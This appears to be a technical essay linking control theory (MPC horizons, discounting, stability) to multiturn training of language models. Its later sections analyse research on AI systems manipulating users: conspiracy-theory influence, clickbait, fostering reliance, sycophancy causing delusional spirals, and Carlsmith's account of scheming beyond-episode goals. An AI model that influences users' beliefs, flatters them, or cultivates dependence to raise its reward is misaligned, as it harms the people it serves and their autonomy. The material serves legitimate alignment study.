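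Grüne illustrates the effect with the system x⁺ = 2x + u and the stage cost u². The state doubles at each step unless the controller pushes against it, and the stage cost penalizes only the push. The state must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The optimal steady state is zero, where no push is needed. Starting from 0.5 with N = 5, each plan first brings the state down and then lets it drift back up to the limit, because stopping the drift would require more pushing. The controller replans before the drift begins, so the closed loop settles close to zero. The remaining distance shrinks exponentially as N grows.

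Grüne's general proof relies on the turnpike. Grüne extends a plan by inserting a step in the middle, as the plan passes the steady state, where the extra step costs little more than a step at the steady state itself. Stability proofs for problems with a target can add the step at the end of the plan, but an economic plan may end far from the steady state, where another step could have a high cost. Under suitable controllability conditions, inserting the step in the middle shows that the average closed-loop cost approaches the cost of the optimal steady state as N grows.

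Replanning doesn't always prevent the drift. Grüne and Zanon (2026), in *Stabilization of strictly pre-dissipative nonlinear receding horizon control by terminal costs*, remove the limits on the state in the same example. Never pushing then has zero cost, so it is the optimal plan however long the horizon N is, and the state doubles forever.

A small terminal cost can solve the problem. With F(x) = cx² and N = 1, the best push leads to the next state 2x/(1 + c), which is closer to zero than x only if c is above 1. Each additional planning step has the same effect as replacing c with 4c/(1 + c). If c starts at 0.1, two extra steps raise it to 0.36 and then 1.07, so the closed loop is stable from N = 3. If c starts at 0, it stays at 0 however long the plan is.

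Grüne and Zanon's general result uses a *storage function* λ, which works like a stock. The system can achieve a lower cost than at the optimal steady state only by drawing this stock down. Without a terminal cost, a plan can therefore have a low cost over the horizon because it depletes the stock before the horizon ends. Grüne and Zanon prove that a terminal cost F restores stability for sufficiently long horizons if F + λ is zero at the optimal steady state and never negative elsewhere. Their proof also requires that the system can reach the steady state at a sufficiently low cost. If F + λ is only bounded from below, they guarantee convergence to a neighbourhood of the steady state that shrinks as the horizon N grows.

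Designers usually don't know λ, but they can calculate its slope at the optimal steady state when they compute that state. *Economic MPC without terminal constraints* (2018) presents "gradient-correcting" end penalties, which use this slope to make the system converge to the steady state itself. In the asset example, the equivalent would be to subtract the right price for each unit of the asset no longer held at the end of the plan.

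### Discounting and stability

Discounting is common in reinforcement learning, but *Stability analysis of discrete-time finite-horizon discounted optimal control* notes that the literature on it focuses mostly on optimality and largely ignores stability.

Even an infinite-horizon controller can fail if δ is too small. In the original machine example, without the gradual correction, leaving the machine alone forever costs 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.6 this is 2.5, less than the reset cost of 3, so the controller never resets the machine.

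Bellman's equation shows how large δ needs to be. With discounting, V(x) = ℓ(x, u) + δV(x⁺) for an optimal action u, so

V(x⁺) = [V(x) − ℓ(x, u)]/δ.

Dividing by δ can make V(x⁺) larger than V(x), in which case V no longer falls towards zero as a Lyapunov function must. It does fall if V(x) is less than ℓ(x, u)/(1 − δ), and the growth bound guarantees this whenever

1/(1 − δ) > γ.

The effective length of the discounted horizon must therefore exceed the growth bound γ. For γ = 4, 10 and 20, δ must be above 0.75, 0.9 and 0.95 respectively. For the machine, γ = 3 and the threshold is two thirds, which is exactly the value of δ at which the controller starts to reset the machine.

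*Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) shows that a δ close enough to 1 brings a general nonlinear system from any bounded set of starting states to within any chosen distance of the target. It also proves stronger forms of stability under stronger assumptions.

Raising δ does not always help, however. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a linear system with two state variables that is unstable under the optimal controller for δ between 0.02 and 0.12, but stable on either side of that range. The system is stable without control, so it remains stable at δ = 0, where the controller takes no action. At slightly larger values, the controller acts but gives too little weight to what happens later.

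Their example also shows that the general conditions can be stricter than necessary. The system is stable for δ just above 0.12 and higher, but an existing test based on the value function guarantees stability only from δ = 0.97, and a new one from 0.30. When the optimal controller is unstable, de Brusse and colleagues construct stable alternatives whose cost is only slightly higher in their examples.

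Discounting helps when the controller's model is inaccurate, because errors far along the plan count for less. Moldenhauer and colleagues calculate that, for an inverted pendulum with a growth bound of about 9.6, setting δ = 0.95 uses up almost half of the stability margin but increases the largest model error for which they can guarantee stability.

### When the terminal value is learned

In reinforcement learning, the terminal value is usually an estimate learned from earlier rewards, so it reproduces whatever those rewards favoured, including influence over users if that paid. Suppose the estimate is wrong by at most e in any state. In an N-step plan the discount shrinks this error to at most δᴺe. The error can raise the score of one plan and lower that of another, so the chosen action can be worse than the best one by at most 2δᴺe. The same loss can occur again at every later step, which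 limits the total loss to

2δᴺe/(1 − δ).

For δ = 0.9 and e = 1, the limit is 18 at N = 1, about 7 at N = 10 and about 0.3 at N = 40. Planning further ahead therefore reduces the harm from a poor terminal value, provided the model that generates the plan is accurate. Without discounting there is no such limit, which is why no horizon length helped the controller that held on to the worthless asset.

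Many learning methods adjust the value function until it satisfies Bellman's equation, but the resulting controller can still be unstable. For the system x⁺ = 2x + u with cost u², a value function of the form px² satisfies the equation if p = 4p/(1 + p), which holds for p = 0 and p = 3. The controller for p = 3 halves the state at each step, while the one for p = 0 lets it double.

*Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) proves that, for continuous-time linear systems with quadratic costs, at most one solution of the Bellman equation gives a stable closed loop. This remains true with discounting, but if the discounting is too fast, no solution gives a stable closed loop.

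## Which control results carry over to conversations

We can treat a conversation as a control problem in which the language model is the controller and the user and the dialogue are the system it acts on. The table matches each part of a control problem to its counterpart in CollabLLM. Wu and colleagues explain CollabLLM in terms of causal effects, so the mapping to control is an inference from their description.

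| Control | Conversation | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|
| State x | The dialogue so far, plus the user's goals and beliefs | The message history and the hidden goal g |
| Action u | A reply | A reply |
| Model f | A prediction of how the user will respond | The user simulator |
| Prediction horizon N | The reply and the turns after it | w + 1, which is 3 for w = 2 |
| Terminal cost F | An estimate of everything after the last simulated turn | A score for the truncated conversation |

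The state and the terminal cost carry over to conversations least exactly. An MPC controller measures the state, but a language model receives only messages, so *Iterative Policy Optimization* defines the state as the full message history. That history is enough to predict the odds of each next message, but two users with identical histories can still believe different things.

A terminal value should estimate the reward still to come, but CollabLLM's judge scores the conversation as it stands when the simulation stops. A good terminal value would credit a clarifying question immediately, even at w = 0.

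*Iterative Policy Optimization* comes closer to the control design. It trains a network on logged conversations to predict the discounted reward that followed each reply, then uses this prediction as the reward in ordinary single-turn training. In control terms, this is N = 1 with a learned terminal value. Training needs no simulated turns. The paper compares this method with a version that treats every turn as a separate problem (δ = 0) on six negotiation tasks. The learned value raised the average discounted reward from 0.58 to 0.70 when the agents divided a set of items, and from 0.28 to 0.35 when they negotiated a job offer. It made almost no difference when they haggled over a price (0.54 and 0.55) or shared camping supplies (0.46 and 0.45).

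### Later turns come from the current model

An MPC controller optimises every step of its plan, whereas the multiturn-aware reward compares only different versions of the current reply, and the model's current policy writes the later replies. This makes it a form of *rollout*, which *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) places at the centre of both fields.

Rollout starts from any existing policy, called the base policy. In each state, it compares the total cost of taking each action and following the base policy afterwards, then picks the action with the lowest total. The resulting policy's total cost is never higher than the base policy's from any starting state, because each choice is at least as good as the base policy's own action, which is always among the options. *Policy iteration* repeats the procedure, using each new policy as the next base policy.

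The first round of rollout often brings most of the gain. For example, in the system x⁺ = 2x + u with cost x² + u², a base policy that shrinks the state by a fifth at each step costs 60 per cent more than the optimum. One round of rollout cuts the excess to 2 per cent, and a second cuts it to less than 0.01 per cent. Bertsekas explains this speed by showing that each round is a step of Newton's method applied to Bellman's equation.

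Rollout can still miss a plan that MPC would find. Suppose a user's program crashes and the right fix depends on whether two version numbers match. Knowing only one number doesn't help, because the other is equally likely to match it or not. The model can ask for one number per turn. Each question reduces the reward by 0.1, and a correct fix adds 1.

- Guessing at once earns 0.5 on average.
- Asking one question and then guessing earns 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.
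- Asking both questions earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

An MPC controller with N = 3 compares whole plans and asks both questions. But if the current model always guesses on its turn, a guess follows the first question in the simulation, so asking that question scores 0.4, which is lower than the score for guessing immediately. A longer window doesn't help, because the model still guesses on its next turn.

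In two rounds, policy iteration can teach the model to ask both questions. When the user has already given one number, asking for the other number scores 0.8 and guessing scores 0.4, so the model learns to ask in the first round. The opening question is then worth 0.8 too, and the model learns to ask it in the second round. The training data must include conversations in which the user has already given one number. Some of these may arise by chance, since language models choose their replies partly at random. The opening question becomes the better choice once the model follows it with the second question more than a quarter of the time.

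*Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (Li and Bertsekas, 2024) gives a similar example for text generation. The aim is to find the most probable sequence, and the base policy always takes the most probable next word. In a constructed case with three states, rollout repeats the base policy's mistake, while optimising two steps together finds the best sequence. If the more likely step has a probability of 0.6 and the sequence has ten steps, the best sequence has a probability of 0.16, compared with 0.006 for the one rollout produces.

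CollabLLM's online versions come close to policy iteration because the model being trained also writes the assistant's turns in the simulations, so the base policy improves as the model does. Wu and colleagues started these versions from models they had trained on pre-generated conversations. The further training raised the task score in five of six comparisons. Policy iteration would be expected to produce this improvement, although another kind of extra training might have had the same effect.

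The formula for α does not carry over to this kind of training. Its proof requires the remainder of an optimal plan to be optimal too, and replies sampled from the current policy need not be optimal. A weaker guarantee does carry over. *Iterative Policy Optimization* proves that if a new policy does at least as well as the old one at every turn, judged by the old policy's action-values, then it does at least as well over whole conversations. The theorem assumes exact action-values and no loss in any state, whereas CollabLLM averages three simulated futures and stops after two turns. The theorem also applies to any reward, so a model rewarded for high sale prices gets better at obtaining them.

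Bertsekas also shows that if the base policy is stable, the rollout policy is stable too, however short the lookahead. But he calls a policy stable if its total cost is finite from every state, and he warns that this may mean little when there is discounting. With δ = 0.9, the value used in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, a cost of at most 1 per turn adds up to a discounted total of at most 10, so every policy would count as stable, even one that never helps anybody.

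### Planning during training and planning in use

CollabLLM simulates future conversation turns only during training. The finished model still reacts to what the user says, but it does not work out a new plan if the user behaves unlike the simulated ones.

Bertsekas calls the two stages off-line training and on-line play, and he thinks on-line play contributes more. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, learns a network that evaluates positions and can also pick a move instantly. Errors in the network make those instant moves too inaccurate, so the program instead searches many moves ahead and uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. This makes it a much stronger player. Bertsekas also mentions a counterexample, a chess program that looks only one step ahead but reaches grandmaster strength with a 270-million-parameter network, so a good enough evaluation can evidently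 replace much of the search.

In the control theorems, the closed loop depends only on the action taken in each state, which suggests that the accuracy of the planning matters more than when it takes place. If a model had learned the reply that an MPC controller would choose in every state, it would behave exactly as that controller does, including its failures. With a short window, it could learn to put off a tedious correction at every turn, like the controller that never resets the drifted machine. Real training falls short of the optimum that the guarantees assume, and it is least reliable in situations that rarely came up in the training conversations.

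### Language systems that replan

Some systems do apply receding-horizon planning to language while in use. In *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) improve the output of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without changing its weights. The model writes several versions of a response, and a reward signal scores their parts, such as a sentence in a translation or a unit test that the code passes. The planner stores the high-scoring parts in a buffer, and the model writes complete new versions that build on them.

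For long answers, textual MPC generated an initial output and then three versions in each of three rounds, for a total of ten generations. GPT-4, used as the judge, ranked the results above the best of twenty independent samples. In translation from Chinese to English, the method scored 94.6, compared with 91.0 for the best of sixty samples and 84.4 for the unaided model. From Chinese to Russian, it scored 91.5, slightly below the 92.6 of a rival method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own output. On 500 short programming problems, textual MPC solved 61 per cent and the rival method 48 per cent. The same tests guided the search and determined whether a problem counted as solved, so this result applies to settings where such tests are available.

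Textual MPC plans within a single response. Its model of the system is exact, because adding a sentence to a text produces that text with the sentence added. The stability theorems require an exact model, which Textual MPC no longer has once a user has to reply.

*Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning method for an agent whose surroundings do respond. The agent carries out household tasks and simple science experiments in text-based simulations. At each step it proposes up to eight actions. A *world model*, here a language model, predicts what the agent would observe after each action, and an evaluator assigns a cost C from 0 to 100 for lack of progress and for risk. Each action's weight is proportional to exp(−C/10), so an action with a cost of 10 gets about twenty times the weight of one with a cost of 40. A final controller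 receives the predictions and weights, chooses an action or writes a new one, carries it out and starts again. The system also stores notes on past successes, failures and wrong predictions.

With the Gemma-4 model, the agent completed 65.7 per cent of the household tasks and 46.7 per cent of the science tasks at the first attempt, compared with 32.8 and 36.7 per cent for the best competing method. With the smaller Qwen3.5 model, a simple agent without a world model did slightly better on the science tasks. Planning also took longer, at 6.7 seconds per step compared with 0.5 to 1.9 seconds for the competing methods.

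Comparing alternatives accounts for only a small part of the gain. When Lu and colleagues let the agent propose just one action per step, it still completed 60.4 per cent of the household tasks. Most of the advantage must come from other parts of the system, such as predicting and evaluating an action before taking it, or the stored notes. The world model predicts only one step, the shortest possible horizon, and the evaluator's judgement of progress serves as a terminal cost. This is evidence that N = 1 can work with a good evaluator, but it comes from simulated kitchens and laboratories, where no one's opinions can change.

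### Tasks that end and chats that do not

The standard stability theory needs a target state with zero cost. A conversation about fixing a program has one, because the user leaves once the code passes its tests and no further cost arises. Bertsekas assumes a final state of this kind, and *Iterative Policy Optimization* ends each conversation in a state after which nothing more happens.

The cost must also stay positive until the task is done, because otherwise delay carries no penalty. CollabLLM's token penalty increases with delay only until it reaches its cap. Beyond that point, it gives the model no reason to solve the problem now if it can solve it one turn later within the window.

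Open-ended chat has no such target. Someone who practises Spanish with a chatbot every evening, or talks to it for company, wants each turn to stay valuable rather than to reach a state in which the conversation is over. Economic MPC, with the best steady state as its benchmark, fits this case better. The end-of-horizon effect also applies, since a reply can use up a user's patience or trust to score higher within the window. This application to chat is an inference. Using the theorems would require identifying a steady state for the user and showing that good plans stay near it, which is difficult for a learner whose Spanish changes from month to month.

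Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, use equations to model how people respond to a recommender. The recommender shows everyone in a network the same item, and users engage more when the item is close to their own opinion. The cost would be zero if all users agreed with the item exactly, but some users are stubborn, so the network can never reach that state. Sprenger and colleagues instead compute the steady state with the lowest cost and require every plan to end there.

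### No measured growth bound

The number of steps needed to guarantee stability depends on the growth bound γ, which nobody has measured for users. In a conversation, γ would bound the ratio of the lowest total cost of resolving the user's problem to the lowest possible cost of the current turn. If each unresolved turn had a cost of 1 and every problem could be resolved at a total cost of 4, γ would be 4, and an MPC controller would need N = 6, or w = 5, to guarantee stability.

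At CollabLLM's N = 3, the formula with a constant growth bound guarantees stability only if γ is below about 2.6. A problem that takes three turns of equal cost exceeds that limit. The formula gives a sufficient condition for an optimising controller, and CollabLLM samples its later turns, so this doesn't show that w = 2 is too short. Wu and colleagues chose w = 2 after testing w = 1, 2 and 3 and weighing the gains against the cost of simulation. Lu and colleagues predict a single step to keep their system simple and efficient.

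In principle, researchers could estimate γ in the way engineers do for a network of stores. They would take a simple policy, such as asking about every ambiguity before answering, and record its total cost until the problem is solved. Dividing this by the smallest possible cost of the first turn gives an upper bound for that starting point. Several obstacles stand between such a figure and a theorem:

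- The bound must hold in every state, so a single user whom no reply can satisfy makes γ infinite.
- Users respond unpredictably. The theorems in question assume that an action leads to one known next state, and a version for average costs would need its own proof.
- γ depends on the designer's choice of cost. Doubling the charge per token changes it, although the users stay the same.

Simulated users would make the measurement easy to repeat, but the result would hold for people only as far as the simulator resembles them.

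### Stability when the state includes beliefs

Stability is almost always desirable in control theory, but it may not be in conversations. If the state includes the user's beliefs and the target specifies what those beliefs should be, a stability theorem guarantees that the controller will change the user's mind. This is an inference for chat assistants, but two models of recommender systems contain theorems of this kind.

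Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, represent each person's opinion as a number x between −1 and 1. The recommender wants everyone to reach 1. A person's next opinion is a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions and the effect of a recommendation u, which is

u · exp(−k(u − x)²).

The constant k measures how readily people reject views far from their own. With k = 4, a recommendation of 1 has an effect of only 0.02 on someone at 0, who finds it too extreme. The most effective recommendation for that person is 0.35, which has an effect of 0.21. Repeatedly recommending a view just ahead of the person's current one moves their opinion to 1 from any starting point. This works even if k isn't known exactly, because using the highest plausible value makes the steps smaller but still moves people to the target.

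A short horizon offers no protection in this model. Grünter and colleagues prove that the recommendation with the largest immediate effect is also the best for every longer horizon, because moving an opinion closer to 1 now never makes it harder to move it closer later. The recommender's success depends on adapting to each person. Sending everyone a constant message of 0.9 can leave a group stuck near 0.05, while a milder message of 0.5 brings everyone to 0.5. A chat assistant can adapt to one person at a time, as the successful policy does. However, their model makes persuasion easier than it is in life. Nobody in it is attached to an initial opinion, and a rejected recommendation pulls a person towards 0 instead of leaving their opinion unchanged.

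In the model by Sprenger and colleagues, people hold on to their initial opinions, and the recommender is rewarded for engagement, not for what users believe. They nevertheless prove that under their MPC controller, users' opinions converge to the steady state with the highest engagement. They compare it with a one-step controller that always recommends the average opinion. In a thousand random networks, the two controllers achieved similar engagement and moved opinions by similar amounts. Most shifts were small, but the largest exceeded 90 per cent under both controllers.

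Planning ahead made a difference in a network of six people, one of whom held an extreme opinion and never changed it. The MPC controller, which planned 50 steps ahead, recommended content close to the extremist's position. That lowered engagement at first but drew the other five towards the extremist, after which a single item could appeal to everyone. The final value of its objective was 57 per cent better than under the one-step controller, and the average shift in opinion was 24.9 per cent larger. The controller had access to everyone's opinions and the exact rules by which they changed, and Sprenger and colleagues doubt that a real system could achieve the same gain.

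CollabLLM's task-success score instead targets the user's own fixed goal, which the conversation can reach without the user wanting anything new. The engagement score is not tied to such a goal, and Sprenger's controller maximised engagement. Tutoring falls between the two, because a student who asks for help with fractions wants their beliefs about fractions to change. A stability theorem would apply to both the tutor and the recommender, because it takes the target as given.

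## When a longer horizon makes influencing users pay

People may judge the same reply differently once a conversation has changed their minds. Most methods for training on human preferences still treat each user's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models users whose preferences change and analyzes when a system earns more reward by changing them.

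### A decision process with a changing user

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of the possible states s and actions a, the probability of each next state, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the user's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the user judges the system's actions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and an action can change θ as well as s. They call this a *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process.

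To measure influence, they compare the system with an *inaction policy*, under which it does nothing at any step. θ can change under inaction too, because people change their minds on their own. A policy influences the user if the sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ … has different probabilities under that policy than under inaction. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal for it influences the user, so there is no incentive in this sense if inaction is also optimal.

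By this definition, the car dealer's high opening price counts as influence, while the question about football does not, because the user wants the same thing before and after it.

The definition does not distinguish good influence from bad. A tutor who corrects a student's mistaken belief about fractions changes θ too. It also covers side effects. If a developer rewarded a system only for acting at random, and random actions happened to shift users' opinions, the system would have an influence incentive even though the shift itself was not rewarded.

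Inaction is hard to define for a chat assistant. It could mean an empty reply, a plain factual one, or a world in which the assistant doesn't exist. In an example about a news recommender, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction but call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

### Paying a cost now for gains later

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob gives a reward of −100 when shown a conspiracy theory. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives +100 for each further one. If the system stops, he returns to his natural state. Their list of optimal policies implies that doing nothing earns 0 while Bob is in his natural state.

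Suppose each reward comes from Bob as he is at that step. Over one step, influencing him earns −100 and inaction earns 0. Over two steps, influence earns −100 + 100 = 0, the same as inaction. Over three steps it earns 100, and each further step adds another 100. The incentive to influence Bob therefore begins at three steps, which corresponds to w = 2.

If the interaction never ends and later rewards are discounted, influence earns

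−100 + 100(δ + δ² + …) = −100 + 100δ/(1 − δ),

which is positive when δ is above 1/2. At δ = 0.9 it comes to 800. More generally, influence that costs c once and then gains g at every later step pays when δ exceeds c/(c + g). If the cost is ten times the gain per step, δ has to be above 0.91.

Resetting the drifted machine involved the same trade-off. If a horizon is long enough for the reset to increase total reward, it is also long enough for influencing users to do so, provided the ratio of initial loss to later gain is the same.

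### Three effects of a longer horizon

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether short or long horizons carry less risk of influencing users. Carroll and colleagues reconcile their views by identifying three effects, which can occur together.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. Some changes take many steps, such as teaching a user a difficult concept or gradually reshaping their preferences. If a change takes ten steps, a system trained on five-step episodes never completes it in training, so it can't learn that the change increases its reward.

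A longer horizon also gives the system more time to make up the reward it loses by influencing a user. The system can change Bob in a single step, so influence is possible even at the shortest horizon, but it has no advantage over inaction until the third step.

The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can include the harm that influence does later. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait, which attracts users immediately but makes them trust the recommender less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary news earns 2 per step and clickbait earns 3, but that clickbait leaves the user disillusioned, so the next step earns 0. Clickbait is the better choice over one step, but the best two-step plan starts with news. News followed by clickbait earns 5, news twice earns 4, and starting with clickbait earns only 3.

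Whether users ever see the clickbait depends on whether the system replans. A recommender that makes a new two-step plan at every step always postpones the clickbait, like the controller that keeps planning to sell its asset, so users see only news. A recommender with a fixed final step shows clickbait at that step. The last reply in a training conversation is in the same position, since no later turn can lower its reward. Extending the window leaves the last reply with this incentive, even if it removes the incentive from every earlier reply.

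Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They also warn that a horizon long enough that clickbait no longer increases total reward may allow a recommender to discover habits that keep users addicted.

As the horizon grows, a single kind of influence can become optimal and then stop being optimal. In one constructed example, influence reduces reward at first, then brings a reward that shrinks by 1 at each step. The system can change the user at any horizon of at least 2 steps, but doing so is optimal only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another example, influence is optimal at every odd horizon and inaction is optimal at every even one. Tests at a few horizons therefore do not establish whether influence is optimal at the horizons between or beyond them.

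### A theorem about sufficiently long horizons

Carroll and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive. Their Theorem 1 applies when

- the numbers of states and actions are finite, and each action has one certain outcome;
- the user has two possible cognitive states and starts in the natural one;
- the system can reach a state in which a particular action changes the user;
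- the change is permanent.

The reward at each step comes from the user as they are at that step. Let r_inf be the average reward per step, over an unlimited future, that some policy can earn after changing the user. Let r_nat be the highest average that any policy can earn without changing the user. If

r_inf − r_nat > ε for some ε > 0,

then every optimal policy influences the user once the horizon is long enough.

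The proof constructs a policy that goes to the state where influence is possible, changes the user, and then earns r_inf on average. It reaches that point in a fixed number of steps, so any reward lost along the way doesn't affect its average over an unlimited future. Its total reward therefore eventually grows by at least ε more per step than that of any policy that doesn't influence the user, and at some point this gain exceeds the reward lost to influencing the user.

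The theorem does not establish how long the horizon must be before influencing users increases total reward. If influence first lowers reward by 100 and then raises it by a steady 0.1 per step, a net gain takes more than a thousand further steps. Almost no conversation lasts that long, though a companion app with daily users might reach that many steps. The result also applies to welcome changes, such as when a student comes to enjoy mathematics and then rates every lesson more highly.

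Bob does not meet the last condition, because he returns to his natural state when the system stops showing him conspiracy theories. But the system can keep him changed by continuing to show them, and the direct calculation gives the same result as the theorem would.

### One conversation at several horizons

The same window can reward both patient help and influence. Suppose a user's spreadsheet shows the wrong totals. The model can guarantee a fix that then fails, give the most likely answer, ask what the totals should include and solve the problem a turn later, or offer a partial repair that leaves the user dependent on the model for every later change. The table lists invented rewards for each turn and the total within each window.

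| Strategy | Reward in each turn | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpromise | 7, −5, 0, 0, 0 … | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Answer | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 … | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Clarify | 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 … | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Foster reliance | −1, 0, 4, 4, 4 … | −1 | −1 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

Overpromising earns the most reward at w = 0. One further turn reveals that the fix failed and gives clarifying its reward, so clarifying earns the most from w = 1 to w = 3. From w = 4 on, fostering reliance earns the most, and its lead over clarifying grows by 4 with every further turn.

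Discounting produces a similar sequence. Over an endless conversation, overpromising earns the most when δ is below 0.2, the plain answer from 0.2 to 0.6, clarifying from 0.6 to about 0.74, and reliance above that. At δ = 0.9, clarifying earns 9 and reliance earns 31.4.

Adding a terminal value can make a short simulation favour the same strategy as a longer one. Suppose the developer keeps w = 1 but adds an accurate estimate of the reward from the next three turns. This adds 12 to reliance and nothing to the other strategies, so reliance scores −1 + 12 = 11 and beats clarifying's 10, just as reliance wins at w = 4. Shortening the rollout therefore doesn't prevent this kind of influence if the terminal value includes the rewards that influence brings.

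In this example, a developer could choose w = 2 and get the clarifying question without the reliance, but only because the help earns its reward sooner. If the spreadsheet needed four turns of investigation before a fix earned the same 10, no window would select the help. It would score nothing up to w = 3 and would lose to reliance by 10 to 11 at w = 4.

Changing the reward is more reliable here than changing the window. If the later visits that come from reliance earn 0 instead of 4, fostering reliance never scores more than −1, and clarifying scores higher at every window from w = 1 up. But those visits are hard to tell apart from the visits of a satisfied user who has new problems to solve, and a reward based on the number of return visits counts both equally.

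### Many small steps under a short window

A model trained with a short window can still move a user's views a long way over many replies, if each reply is rewarded within the window. Suppose people rate a reply one point higher if it goes slightly further than their own view, and each such reply moves that view by 1 on a scale of 100. A model trained at w = 0 learns to go slightly further every time. After 60 replies, the user's view has moved by 60, although no reply was rewarded for changing it.

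*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this kind of drift. The simulated user starts out 50 per cent confident that a false statement is true. In each round, she says at random that the statement is true or that it is false, with probabilities that match her current beliefs. A sycophantic chatbot replies with the piece of evidence that best supports what she just said, inventing it if necessary. She then updates her belief as probability theory prescribes, assuming that the chatbot chose its evidence impartially.

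The chatbot chooses each reply based only on the current round and has no goal of convincing her. But each reply that favours the false statement multiplies the odds she gives it by 1.5. The first raises her confidence from 50 to 60 per cent, and the second raises it to 69 per cent. As her confidence grows, she becomes more likely to voice the same opinion again and receive more support for it. Once the replies in favour outnumber those against by twelve, she is over 99 per cent confident.

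Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user reached 99 per cent confidence in the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations with one that was sycophantic in every round. Even sycophancy in a tenth of the rounds raised the rate significantly. A chatbot that made up evidence at random misled users less often than the sycophantic one, so the harm did not come from false evidence alone.

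They also tested two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence lowered the rate, but the chatbot could still mislead users by choosing which facts to mention. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, and it made very frequent sycophancy less effective because users could detect it. The problem remained even when they combined the two remedies.

The simulated user reasons better than people do, but the chatbot is her only source of information. Someone who also talks to friends or reads the news may correct the drift. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines real conversations from people who had gone through such spirals. In these logs, 37.5 per cent of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user, and the chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs. Validation was common in these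 conversations that went wrong, but the logs can't be used to estimate how often it leads other users astray.

In the model by Sprenger and colleagues, people's attachment to their original opinions limits the total drift. They calculate the range of opinions in which a recommender can keep its users, which is the same whatever the recommender's horizon. For example, suppose a user's next opinion gives a weight of λ to the original opinion and the rest to a mixture of 90 per cent current opinion and 10 per cent recommendation. If the user starts at 0.2 and the system always recommends 1, the opinion settles at 0.58 for λ = 0.1 and at 0.93 for λ = 0.01. A recommender with a one-step horizon can produce the whole shift if each recommendation along the way earns enough reward by itself.

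### Goals that reach beyond the training episode

The calculations so far show which behaviour earns the most reward, but a trained model may still pursue consequences that come later than any that affected its reward. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this possibility in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He defines the *incentivised episode* as the period over which training actively pushes a model to optimise. A *beyond-episode goal* concerns what happens after that period.

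The incentivised episode can be shorter than a training conversation, as with CollabLLM's rollout window, or longer than it looks. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that picks one video at a time by predicting how long the user's whole session will last. If its developers repeatedly retrain the predictor on the resulting sessions, the procedure amounts to policy iteration. It can then approach the best policy for whole sessions if the predictions are accurate, even though each choice covers only one video.

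Carlsmith's main argument against expecting beyond-episode goals is that training provides no direct pressure towards them. If a model gives up reward within the episode for something later, training penalises it. This holds whether an episode lasts five minutes or a month. Training on month-long episodes gives a model an incentive to optimise for outcomes throughout the month, but not in the following year.

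Carlsmith still thinks that longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. A model that trains on month-long tasks practices reasoning about distant consequences, and it may apply those habits to goals without a time limit. He presents this as a plausible guess. He also mentions a related intuition that a model used to long horizons might stop caring where they end, but he calls it very hazy.

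Short episodes can also produce long-term goals if the developer wants them. To train a model to raise next year's profits, an evaluator can reward each action now according to how much it seems likely to raise them, since the developer can't wait a year after every action. MONA, a training method that limits optimisation to single steps, relies on this kind of foresight. The model may learn to pursue the profits themselves, or only the evaluator's approval. Carlsmith adds that the evaluator can miss harmful side effects that a year of real results would reveal, so the developer may instil a different long-term goal from the intended one.

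In his account, a beyond-episode goal can arise in two ways. Training may produce it as a by-product, and the model then behaves well during training because that serves the goal. Or training may select the goal because it motivates the model to score well. Either way, a short reward horizon removes the direct incentive for long-term influence but does not prove that the trained model has no long-term aims.

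### Whose judgement the reward uses

Whether influencing the user increases the reward also depends on which version of the user supplies it. The table shows six of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. Its third column gives the optimal behaviour towards Bob if he starts in his natural state.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Optimal behaviour towards Bob | Main weakness |
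|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Inaction | Holds users to their first preferences |
| Real-time reward | The user at each step | Influence from three steps | Favours making users easier to please |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Influence at every horizon | Ignores earlier objections |
| Natural shifts | The user as they would have become without the system | Inaction | Gives up on improving people's preferences beyond their natural development |
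| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each step, with influence forbidden | Inaction | Often leaves little except inaction |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the user, each of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Inaction | Often leaves only inaction |

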